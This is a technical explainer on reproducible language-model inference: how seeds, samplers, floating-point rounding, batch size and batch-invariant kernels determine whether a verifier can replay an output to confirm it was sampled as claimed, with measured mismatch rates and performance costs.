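# Reproducible inference as proof that a language model's output was sampled as claimed

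## What it means to prove that an output was sampled as claimed

A large language model writes a text one piece at a time. For each piece, it computes the probability of every possible option, and a program called a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. The provider, who runs the model, can therefore claim that a text came from a specific model with specific settings and a specific seed, the number from which the sampler derived all its random draws. Reproducible inference means running the model so that another party, the verifier, can repeat the computation and get the same text, or very nearly the same text. This repetition is called a replay, and a successful replay is evidence for the provider's claim.

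People want this evidence for different reasons. A customer may wonder whether the provider quietly serves a cheaper, compressed copy of the advertised model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the threat of an intruder on a company's servers who hides the model's stolen weights in the word choices of ordinary replies. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers rival states that agree to restrain AI development and need to check each other's computers. All of them need to know whether a text was randomly sampled from the model or was chosen or altered by someone. They can't tell by reading it, because the model might easily have written the altered text itself.

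### From a text to probabilities

Language models work on tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

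Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when it is low and flattens it when it is high. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of an assistant handling a refund request, with four candidate tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Lowering T to 0.5 raises the first probability to 0.869, and raising T to 2 lowers it to 0.453. At temperature zero, serving software usually skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

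Two filters often come next. Top-k filtering keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p filtering keeps the shortest list of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those of the kept tokens to sum to 1. In the refund example, top-k with k = 2 leaves two tokens with probabilities of about 0.759 and 0.241, while top-p with p = 0.9 leaves three tokens. The sampler then picks a token, the software appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position.

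The model, prompt and settings together give every possible complete text a probability. These probabilities form the base distribution, and "sampled as claimed" means that the text is an honest draw from it. The base distribution includes any leanings the model has, so a model that its developers trained to praise a sponsor will praise the sponsor in honest samples too.

### How a seed fixes the draws

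Samplers usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that yields the same stream of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal consider two copies of a model with the same weights, the same text so far and generators in the same state. The copies compute the same probabilities, draw the same random number, and choose and append the same token. Their text and generator states still match, so by induction they write the same text to the end. The argument assumes that equal inputs give equal logits, which can fail on graphics processors (GPUs) because rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers.

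Two samplers are in common use. The inverse probability transform needs one random number per position. Rinberg and colleagues give it in this form:

1. Hash the seed together with the token's position, and turn the result into a number u between 0 and 1.
2. Add up the probabilities in vocabulary order, noting the running total at each token.
3. Return the first token whose running total exceeds u.

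A token with probability 0.3 covers three tenths of the interval from 0 to 1, so u lands on it 30% of the time.

Gumbel-max sampling needs a random number for every token in the vocabulary:

1. From the seed and the position, derive for each token i a noise value gᵢ that follows the standard Gumbel distribution. Taking −log(−log u) of a uniform random number u produces such a value.
2. Set the logits of filtered-out tokens to minus infinity, and add T · gᵢ to each of the others.
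3. Return the token with the highest sum.

This second recipe also respects the probabilities exactly. The logarithm of pᵢ equals zᵢ/T minus a constant that is the same for every token, so step 2 ranks the tokens just as log pᵢ + gᵢ would. (The printed pseudocode of Rinberg and colleagues adds the noise to the probability itself, an error that does not appear in their text.) The noise gᵢ equals −log eᵢ, where eᵢ is an exponentially distributed random number. *Gumbel-Max Trick*, a short online derivation, shows that the chosen token is therefore the one with the largest pᵢ/eᵢ. This is also the token with the smallest eᵢ/pᵢ, a quantity that behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate pᵢ. Among independent events of this kind, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate, so token i is chosen with probability pᵢ.

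*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) attributes Gumbel-max to vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, and the inverse transform to Hugging Face's software library. The second attribution needs correcting. In *Sampling*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, joaogante explained that generation relies on the sampling operations of frameworks such as PyTorch, and in PyTorch that operation is torch.multinomial. K. Frank explained in *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator* that this function divides the probabilities by exponential noise and returns the position of the largest result, which is another form of Gumbel-max. Frank did the division by hand for four distributions and five seeds and matched the function's output all 20 times. A verifier who relied on *DiFR*'s attribution and replayed such outputs with the inverse transform would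 reject outputs that had been sampled as claimed.

Even within one engine, the verifier has to know which sampler ran, because the noise a seed produces depends on the code that expands it. In vLLM's *topk_topp_sampler*, a request that carries its own seed gets exponential noise from its own generator. A request without a seed but with top-k or top-p filtering may go to a faster routine, which the documentation describes as statistically equivalent but not guaranteed to return the same tokens. The CPU path expands seeds in yet another way.

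An example with three tokens and T = 1 shows what a replay has to reproduce. Its two cases differ only in the noise on the second token.

| Token | Probability | Log of probability | Noise, case A | Sum, case A | Noise, case B | Sum, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | −0.511 | 0.10 | −0.411 | 0.10 | −0.411 |
| Second | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.95 | −0.254 | 0.80 | −0.404 |
| Third | 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.40 | −1.903 | 0.40 | −1.903 |

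In case A, the second token wins by 0.157, even though it is half as probable as the first. A verifier who derives the same noise will choose the same token unless rounding shifts the gap between the two logits by more than 0.157. In case B, the second token wins by only 0.007, so if the verifier's logit for the first token is 0.01 higher than the provider's, the first token wins instead. This is a benign mismatch, since both parties are honest. Small errors can also change which token the inverse transform selects. With these probabilities, u = 0.599 selects the first token, but if an error lowers that token's probability from 0.600 to 0.598, the same u selects the second.

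### Why checking is faster than writing

A verifier can need less computer time than the provider because it already has the finished text and can process its tokens in parallel. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) divides generation into two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in a single parallel pass. In decode, it runs once for each new token, and these runs must happen in sequence because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

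The verifier can skip the second phase by feeding the prompt and the claimed output to the model as one long input, which produces the logits for every position in one pass, as Rinberg and colleagues describe. The verifier then derives the noise for each position from the recorded seed and compares the winning token with the claimed one. Each comparison uses the preceding tokens as the provider reported them, so a benign mismatch early in the text does not disrupt later comparisons. If every position matches, the text is the one that the seed yields, by the induction described above.

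The difference in speed comes mostly from memory. During decode, the chip loads the model's weights at every step but uses them for only one token of each text, which leaves its arithmetic units idle, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). During prefill, it loads the weights once for all the input tokens. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) measured that prefill kept the processors busy while using only about 20% to 30% of the memory bandwidth, which fits this explanation. Providers narrow the gap by decoding many requests in a batch, so that the chip loads the weights once per step for all of them. They cannot close it entirely because each request also has its own KV cache, which stores intermediate values for earlier tokens. The chip rereads this cache at every step, as *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains.

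*SARATHI* (2023) measured the effect for a 13-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Decoding a token took 200 times as long as prefilling one when the server handled a single request, 100 times as long with two requests and 16.7 times as long with eighteen. For verification in practice, Karvonen and colleagues expect prefill to process three to five times as many tokens per second as decode, while Rinberg and colleagues expect three to ten times as many. The lower figures are safer for budgeting a check on a busy service.

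### From a matching replay to an honest sample

A replay that matches shows that a certain seed yields a certain text. It takes a longer argument to conclude that the text is an honest sample, and that argument has five premises:

1. The output is a function of the model, the prompt, the settings, the seed and the execution details.
2. A verifier can recompute that function exactly or within a known tolerance.
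3. The provider did not choose the seed with the outputs in view.
4. The provider could not foresee what the verifier would check.
5. The record is complete and contains what users received.

If all five hold, the output is a sample from the base distribution up to a bounded slack.

Experiments can settle the first two. Cankaya ran models on two common inference engines and got bit-for-bit identical results as long as the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of the model among chips and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed models that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. A verifier who knows these details can therefore test for an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues assume the verifier knows less, and they accept small deviations. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider and verifier used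 the same seed, and where tokens differed, there were typically only two or three alternatives.

The other premises concern the provider's conduct, and numerical precision cannot replace them. A provider who tries a thousand seeds and reports the one with the most convenient text will pass an exact replay. The argument therefore requires a committed seed, meaning one fixed in a binding record before the provider can see the outputs. A provider who knows which replies the verifier will examine can generate those as claimed and cheat on the rest. A provider who logs one text and sends the user another will pass every check of the log.

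Auditors in other fields have met the same difficulties with timing. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a scheme in which the auditor first publishes a statement and later hashes it together with a public random value that did not exist at the time of publication. *VeriLLM* (2025) applies a similar order of events to inference. The computers that run the model first commit to their internal values, and a hash of all the commitments then determines the positions to check. Rinberg and colleagues instead assume that the selection is private and cannot be manipulated. Their guarantees depend on this assumption, on a tamper-evident log of every input, output and seed, and on a rule that no message leaves the data centre without a matching input.

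The sampler turns evenly distributed seeds into texts with the frequencies of the base distribution. Given the premises, a text generated from a seed the provider didn't influence is therefore an honest draw, to the extent that the pseudorandom generator approximates chance. If the replay must match exactly, the provider has no room to alter that text. A tolerance gives a dishonest provider some freedom at near ties. For example, a verifier who accepts deviations of up to 0.05 would accept either the first or the second token in case B, but only the second in case A. The provider can also alter outputs that nobody checks, so its total freedom depends on how common near ties are and how many altered outputs can go unchecked.

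This is useful in practice because it rules out selection and steering. Suppose that a provider generates ten replies to every question and sends the one that most flatters an advertiser. The model could have written any of them, so no single reply looks wrong. An investigator with only the outputs would have to estimate how often the provider sends each possible text, and Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of just 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. Replay avoids this estimate by comparing one text with the text that its seed should have produced.

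Statistical tests check only whether many outputs, taken together, resemble those of the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated one such test, based on the average predictability of the tokens, by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until its average matched the reference model's. Their comparison under a shared seed still detected the substitution.

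## Why the same seed can give different text

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the total. For example, a calculator that keeps four significant digits computes (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 1000, because it rounds 1000.4 down to 1000 both times. It computes 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 1001, because it first adds the small numbers to get 0.8, then rounds 1000.8 up. Rounded addition is therefore not associative, unlike exact addition, where regrouping the terms never changes the total.

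Language models commonly run in bf16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, and 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the order of addition can change a total in this format, using 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives the next bf16 value above 1, while adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives exactly 1. Both orders give the same total in fp32, a 32-bit format, but in general extra digits reduce such discrepancies without eliminating them. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, using ordinary Python arithmetic, for the September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The true total was zero, but he got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of it.

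### Where a model adds, and what fixes the order

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists four places where transformers, the standard design for language models, add many numbers: matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation and communication between GPUs. In each, the order of addition depends on the kernel, the small GPU program that carries out the operation. Software libraries contain many kernels for the same operation and choose among them by the shape of the input to maximise speed.

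Matrix multiplication takes the most time. Each entry of the result is a sum of products, often thousands of them. A kernel usually divides the result into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's cores, which computes each sum from beginning to end. With tiles of 128 by 128 entries, a 1,024 by 1,024 result has only 64 tiles, while an H100 chip has 132 cores. A split-K kernel uses the idle cores by dividing each sum among several cores and adding up the partial results, so the same terms are grouped differently when they are added.

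Tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers, add the products in groups. On an A100, the circuit adds eight products to the running total at once, and one instruction chains two of these steps. As Cankaya explains, the hardware fixes this order, though software can pick a different instruction. For a single request, the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores.

Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text does, and kernels often split them among cores too. The result can also depend on which tokens are already stored and which are new. Thinking Machines gave the example of a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored tokens separately from new ones. It needs five blocks for 80 stored and 48 new tokens but only four if all 128 are new, so the sums are grouped differently.

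Normalisation rescales a token's internal values using the average of their squares. A kernel with many tokens to process can give each one to a single core, but a kernel with few tokens may split each average among several. When GPUs share a matrix multiplication, each holds a partial sum, and they must add these together. Gond and colleagues list one common method, which passes the data around a ring, as sensitive to the batch size and to a request's place in the batch. Assigning whole layers to different GPUs avoids this sum. Cankaya ran a model this way on one, two and four GPUs and got identical results.

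### Racing threads or server load?

Most kernels in a model's forward pass, the computation from input tokens to logits, combine partial results in a fixed order, so the order in which GPU threads finish doesn't change the result. Finishing order can matter only if a kernel uses atomic additions, where each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Thread timing is still a popular explanation for changing outputs, and Yuan and colleagues write that thread scheduling determines the order of the sum. Horace He quoted a passage from their paper and disputed it. In the Thinking Machines test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and returned the same bits every time.

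In the post, Thinking Machines attributes the variation to server load. When more requests arrive at around the same time, the server runs them in a larger batch, which changes the shape of the matrices. A different shape can require a different kernel, tile size or split, and so a different reduction order. Thinking Machines demonstrated this by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms ran up to a million. Repeating either calculation gave the same result as before. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore produce the same output, but users can't see or control the rest of the traffic, so to them the output appears to vary at random.

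The post also reports a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, writing 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which keep the reduction order the same at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

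That last result is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation, and later experiments support it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran each text alone twice before running it in a batch. Repeating the solo run never changed a token, but batching did. Yuan and colleagues' experiments also fit the explanation. They compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, and each of these factors can change the reduction order without a race between threads.

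A verifier needs little extra information to replay a run exactly. Cankaya found that the number of requests in a batch could change a result, but their contents never did. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, gave the same result. The verifier therefore needs to know the batch size at each step, but doesn't need to see other customers' texts.

Atomic additions are the exception. Their order depends on which core finishes first, so no record of batch sizes can make a kernel that uses them repeatable. Cankaya found them while testing Qwen 3 8B in GPTQ, a format that compresses a model's weights to small integers. Repeated runs matched with Marlin, vLLM's default kernel for this format. When Marlin was switched off, vLLM fell back on a kernel called exllama, which adds partial results atomically, and the probabilities changed from run to run. Repeated runs of a copy compressed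 in AWQ, another integer format, matched exactly, so compression itself is not the cause. Some split-K kernels also use atomic additions, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026).

### Three properties that people confuse

"Deterministic inference" can refer to any of three properties, and a system may have one without the others.

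| Property | What differs between the two runs | Usual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical results on repeated runs | Nothing | Holds unless a kernel uses atomic additions |
| Batch invariance | The number of requests processed together | Fails with standard kernels, except at some input shapes |
| Identical results on different hardware | The model of chip | Fails with standard kernels |

Batch invariance sometimes appears by accident. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested a small Qwen model in bf16 on texts of different lengths. At 256 tokens, batching changed the gap between the two highest logits at more than half of all positions. At 512 tokens, it changed none at any of the three batch sizes tested. At 384 tokens, batches of eight and sixteen had an effect, but a batch of 32 did not. An engineer who tested only at 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the system was batch-invariant.

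Results also depend on the hardware. Two cards of the same model give the same results, and Cankaya got identical results from A100s at two hosting companies. Different models of chip rarely give identical results, even at 32-bit precision. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications through NVIDIA's standard library on three of its chips, the A100, L40S and H100, and none of the seven gave the same bits on all three. This is partly because the library uses different kernels for different chips.

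The remaining mismatch comes from the matrix instructions run by tensor cores and their equivalents, which add numbers in an order that ordinary software settings don't control. Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, compared an NVIDIA A100 with an AMD MI210. For a model with 8 billion parameters, fewer than one in ten logits were identical on the two chips. To find the cause, they ran a single matrix multiplication in several ways. More than 90% of the results differed when the chips used their matrix instructions, but all 15,552 agreed when both chips added the products one at a time.

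Some differences that appear to come from hardware are caused by changes in the prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompts changed, which altered as many as 37.6% of the outputs in a comparison that otherwise showed no divergence. A log intended for replay should therefore record the exact input tokens.

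### From a rounding difference to a different text

Most rounding differences leave the chosen token unchanged. Under greedy decoding, the token changes only if rounding reverses the order of the two highest logits, which requires a near-tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared solo runs with batches of 32 at 32,640 positions, using the 16-bit format fp16. The chosen token changed at 62 positions, all among the 1,405 where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart.

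Coarser number formats have larger rounding errors, which can reverse the order of more nearly tied tokens. The fp16 format has three more significant binary digits than bf16, so its steps are one eighth the size. In a second comparison by the same authors, also over 32,640 positions, no tokens changed in fp32, 45 changed in fp16 and 320 changed in bf16. The typical disturbance was eight times larger in bf16 than in fp16, which matches the difference in step size.

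Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which the most likely token changed between runs. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a logit gap of ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125, which is one bf16 step for logits between 16 and 32, so a shift of one step was enough to make the two tokens almost equally likely.

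Fixing the seed doesn't remove this problem, as the earlier three-token example showed. Two tokens can still have nearly equal sums of logit and noise, even when one is much more probable than the other, and rounding can then change which one is chosen.

Once a token differs, the model is continuing a different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests, each with 512 output tokens, through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then under changing load. The two versions of a reply often agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

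Yuan and colleagues describe this as small errors accumulating during generation, but Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found no such build-up. They measured how far the KV cache, which stores values for earlier tokens, deviated from that of a reference run. The deviation stayed flat until the first changed token, where it jumped about fortyfold in the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. This means that longer texts are more likely to diverge because they contain more near-ties, each with its own risk of changing a token, rather than because an error grows while the text still matches.

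The consequences can still be large. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics problems, using greedy decoding in bf16. Across their 12 configurations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answer to a given problem typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. In fp32, both figures were zero on the same problems.

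### How often honest replays disagree

Chu and colleagues measured how often tokens changed under greedy decoding for five models on mathematics and programming tasks. They counted positions only up to the first difference in each text, because later tokens follow different preceding text. Between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens changed for two Llama models, and between 0.47% and 1.27% for the other three models. In four of the five models, the replacement was always among the three tokens with the highest logits. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about a tenth of the replacements ranked below fiftieth. A verifier who assumed that rounding only swaps the highest-ranked tokens would therefore reject some honestly generated tokens.

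*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports the closest measurements to a real replay check for sampling with a fixed seed. They provide a baseline of honest behaviour for a test that accumulates evidence of hidden messages over many replies. Four models each wrote 250 replies of up to 512 tokens at temperature 1, and a replay compared every token with the one the seed prescribed. The last column of the table, calculated here from the paper's means, shows how many replies would contain a mismatch if mismatches were independent and equally likely in every reply.

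| Model | Type | Tokens that differ | Replies with a mismatch | Mean mismatches per reply | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 | 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 | 99% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 | 99.6% |

A verifier who rejected every reply containing a benign mismatch would reject between 41% and 87% of honest replies. Server load can't explain these mismatches, because the experiment ran one request at a time. A replay can differ from the original even on an idle server. For example, if the replay processes the finished text in one pass, its matrices have different shapes from those used in token-by-token generation.

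The expected figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. With a mean of 0.83 mismatches per reply, the chance of no mismatch is e^(−0.83) ≈ 0.44, so 56% of replies should have at least one. Only 41% did, so the mismatches are concentrated in fewer replies than they would be if they were independent. The same holds for the other three models.

Length must explain part of the clustering, since a longer reply has more chances to contain a mismatch, but it probably doesn't explain all of it for Qwen3-32B. That model's replies averaged 447 tokens out of a possible 512. Even if every reply had been either empty or full length, the most uneven split possible, about 82% would have contained a mismatch, slightly more than the 79% observed. Some prompts probably lead to more near-ties than others. A verifier should therefore measure the false-alarm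 rate on whole replies instead of deriving it from the rate per token.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The two mixture-of-experts models in the table have about three to four times the token mismatch rate of the two dense models. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while each expert layer in a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. If two experts nearly tie for the last place, a rounding difference can replace one with the other, which changes the layer's output abruptly instead of slightly.

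Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because their four models also differ in family and in the kernels they use. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. Ma and colleagues ran the same texts from Qwen3-30B-A3B through an inference program and a training program. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The two programs' output distributions also differed more than twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as they did for a dense Qwen model. When the training program was forced to reuse the inference program's choice of experts, nearly nine tenths of the excess over the dense model disappeared.

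So switched experts caused most of the extra disagreement in that comparison. But the 94% figure is probably too high for two runs of the same inference program, because training and inference software differ in much more than batch size.

Replaying a computation at higher precision than the provider used can move a verifier's results further from the provider's. Fuadi and colleagues kept the NVIDIA run in bf16 and raised most of the AMD run's calculations to 32 bits. This cut the squared error in the logits by 43% for their dense 8-billion-parameter model, but increased it by 11% for OLMoE, where the two runs also selected the same experts less often.

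### Image generators

Text-to-image models have the same problem, though users often assume that a prompt and a seed determine the picture. In *Reproducible by Seed?* (November 2026), Conde, Qi and colleagues tested six of these models on three types of GPU. Repeating a run exactly, with the same batch, always reproduced the image bit for bit. Generating an image in a batch instead of alone changed it in almost every case. The exception was HiDream-O1, which gave identical images at every batch size in bf16 and in an 8-bit integer format, but not in an 8-bit floating-point one.

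The size of the change varied widely between models. Conde and colleagues scored the similarity of the solo and batched images on a scale where 1 means identical. In bf16, FLUX 3 Klein averaged 0.999, so its changes were practically invisible. Janus-Pro-7B averaged only about 0.4 on 100 prompts. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, meaning that it builds an image token by token, as a language model builds text. The other autoregressive model in the study also changed more than any of the diffusion models, which refine the whole image in repeated steps. This fits what happens in text, where one changed token affects everything after it. Switching between two types of GPU altered Janus-Pro's images about as much as batching did.

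Most of the batched images were as good as the originals, so a viewer would have no reason to suspect a change. Images with numbers were sometimes worse. Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when it generated the image alone, but got the digits wrong in a batch.

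## Kernels that give the same result at any batch size

A provider can stop server load from affecting the generated text by running batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests the server is processing. The order can still depend on the request itself, such as the length of its prompt, as long as the same token in the same text always gets the same order. Thinking Machines built such kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that add many numbers when a model runs on a single GPU.

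### Fixing the order in each operation

Normalisation is the easiest operation to make independent of batch size. The kernel assigns each token to one core, which computes the token's whole average. When there are more tokens than cores, each core handles several tokens, and the order of addition within each token stays the same. In small batches, some cores get no token, which slows the kernel, but splitting the averages among them would change the order. Thinking Machines accepts the loss because a small batch finishes quickly anyway. The alternative is to split every average the same way at every batch size, which keeps the cores busy in small batches but creates unnecessary work in large ones.

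For matrix multiplication, the kernel uses the same tile size and tensor-core instruction for all inputs, and no split-K. Each core then computes every sum in its tile from beginning to end. Small batches again slow down the most, because an instruction built for 256 rows wastes seven eighths of its work on a batch of 32, and without split-K there may be too few tiles to occupy all the cores. At larger sizes, the speed rises and falls as the batch grows, because a batch that slightly overfills its tiles needs extra ones that are mostly empty. However, the model's internal width usually provides enough tiles, and Thinking Machines' kernel was only about 20% slower than cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library.

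Attention is harder because the server may process a text all at once or in pieces. A kernel that handles stored and new tokens separately groups its sums differently in the two cases, as in the earlier example of 80 stored and 48 new tokens. To prevent this, the server can write the new tokens' keys and values, the numbers that attention reads for each token, into the KV cache before the attention kernel starts. The kernel then reads them all from one consistent layout.

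Long texts also require the kernel to split its sums among cores, since a single request in decode would otherwise leave most of the GPU idle. Ordinary kernels choose the number of splits that will fill the chip, which depends on the rest of the batch. Fixing that number at four would not be enough, because the boundaries would still depend on how many tokens the server processes together. Four equal splits of 1,000 stored tokens have boundaries at 250, 500 and 750, but if the server processed the thousandth token together with the next 200, the boundaries would fall at 300, 600 and 900. Thinking Machines therefore fixed the size of each split. With a size of 256, the boundaries for 1,000 tokens always fall at 256, 512 and 768, and the last split takes the remaining 232 tokens. As a result, the kernel cannot always divide the work evenly or use exactly as many cores as are free.

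The scheduler, which decides what the GPU processes next, must also cut prompts only at these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes the problem for SGLang, another open-source inference engine. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens each arrive, the server processes up to 8,192 tokens per pass, and the split size is 2,048. The first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second, so an ordinary scheduler would cut the second prompt there, 144 tokens into its second split. The position of the cut would depend on the length of another customer's prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of the split size and leaves the rest for the next pass.

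The same mode lets each request carry its own seed, which a hash function uses to generate the noise for Gumbel-max sampling. LMSYS tested the mode in randomly composed batches, using prompts that shared a long opening. Over 50 trials, normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs, while deterministic mode always produced only one.

### What the fixed order costs

Published slowdowns range from a small overhead to the loss of three quarters of a server's throughput. Thinking Machines timed 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens from Qwen3-8B and called its own kernels unoptimised. In September 2025, LMSYS reported that SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with its two faster attention kernels. *IsoMoE* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a loss of up to 52% from the conference version of the LLM-42 paper. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest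 loss, from tests of the batch-invariant mode of a recent version of vLLM on three large models. DeepSeek reports only a small overhead for its V4 model.

Some of these sources report extra time and others report lost throughput. We converted both to one scale in the last column of the table.

| Source | Model and GPU | Baseline | Reported result | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, first version | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | vLLM | 55 s instead of 26 s | 53% |
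| Thinking Machines, better attention kernel | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | vLLM | 42 s instead of 26 s | 38% |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, H200 | SGLang | 24–55% more time | 20–36% |
| Gond and colleagues, large offline jobs | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | SGLang | 24–36% less throughput | 24–36% |
| Gond and colleagues, 11 requests | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | SGLang | 415 instead of 931 tokens per second | 55% |
| Gu and colleagues, citing LLM-42 | Llama 3 models, H100 | SGLang | Up to 52% less throughput | Up to 52% |
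| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3, Hy3 | vLLM | Up to 74% less throughput | Up to 74% |

When measured on the same scale, the performance losses reported by SGLang's developers and their critics are nearly the same for large jobs. Much of the remaining variation comes from batch size. With only 11 requests, the fixed-size tiles are mostly empty, and the loss is about twice as large as in many of the offline jobs.

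The slowdown also depends on how fast the ordinary kernels are. Gond and colleagues ran the matrix multiplication kernel from Thinking Machines on an H100 and measured a peak of 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. This 63% loss is three times what Thinking Machines had found. cuBLAS uses newer features of the chip that the batch-invariant kernel does not. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one decode step for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4, mostly because of matrix multiplication. Normalisation added only 0.2 milliseconds to a step of Qwen3-235B.

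DeepSeek's small overhead is plausible for a company that can tune its kernels to its own model and hardware. Gond and colleagues acknowledge that such tuning could reduce the overhead, but they consider it too much work for engines that must support many models and chips.

Users of a busy service may notice a bigger slowdown than these percentages indicate, because requests queue when a server slows down. At 12 requests per second, Gond and colleagues measured a median response time of 4.64 seconds in deterministic mode and 2.15 seconds in normal mode. At 18 requests per second, the medians were 10.6 and 2.84 seconds. The slowdown affects every user, since all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels, even when only one needs a reproducible answer, as in the test with 11 requests.

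### Keeping the fast kernels

Batch invariance is stricter than a reproducible server needs. Zhao and colleagues give a formal definition for a kernel Fₙ that processes a batch X of n items. The kernel is batch-invariant if

xᵢ = x′ⱼ ⇒ Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ for all n, m, i and j

so that equal items get equal results in any two batches, whatever their sizes. It is position-invariant if, for every reordering P of the batch,

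Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X)

which means only that an item keeps its result when it moves to another place in a batch of the same size. Most standard kernels are position-invariant. The exceptions include attention with a variable number of splits and sums that GPUs pass around a ring. A server that always runs batches of one size can therefore keep most of its fast kernels.

To keep results the same at any batch size, Zhao and colleagues' CoRun system processes each prompt alone, so that no other request can affect the shape of the calculation. During decode, it pads every batch with dummy entries up to the server's maximum, which was 256 requests in the tests. It also avoids splitting attention sums during decode, adds results from different GPUs in a fixed tree, and ties each random number generator to a request instead of a place in the batch.

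The proof is by induction. Two runs of a request start with identical stored values because each processes the prompt alone. If their values match before a decode step, they match afterwards, because the batch has the same size and the kernels are position-invariant. Both runs then draw the same random number and choose the same token. The proof holds only if the contents of other requests don't affect a request's values, which Cankaya's experiments support.

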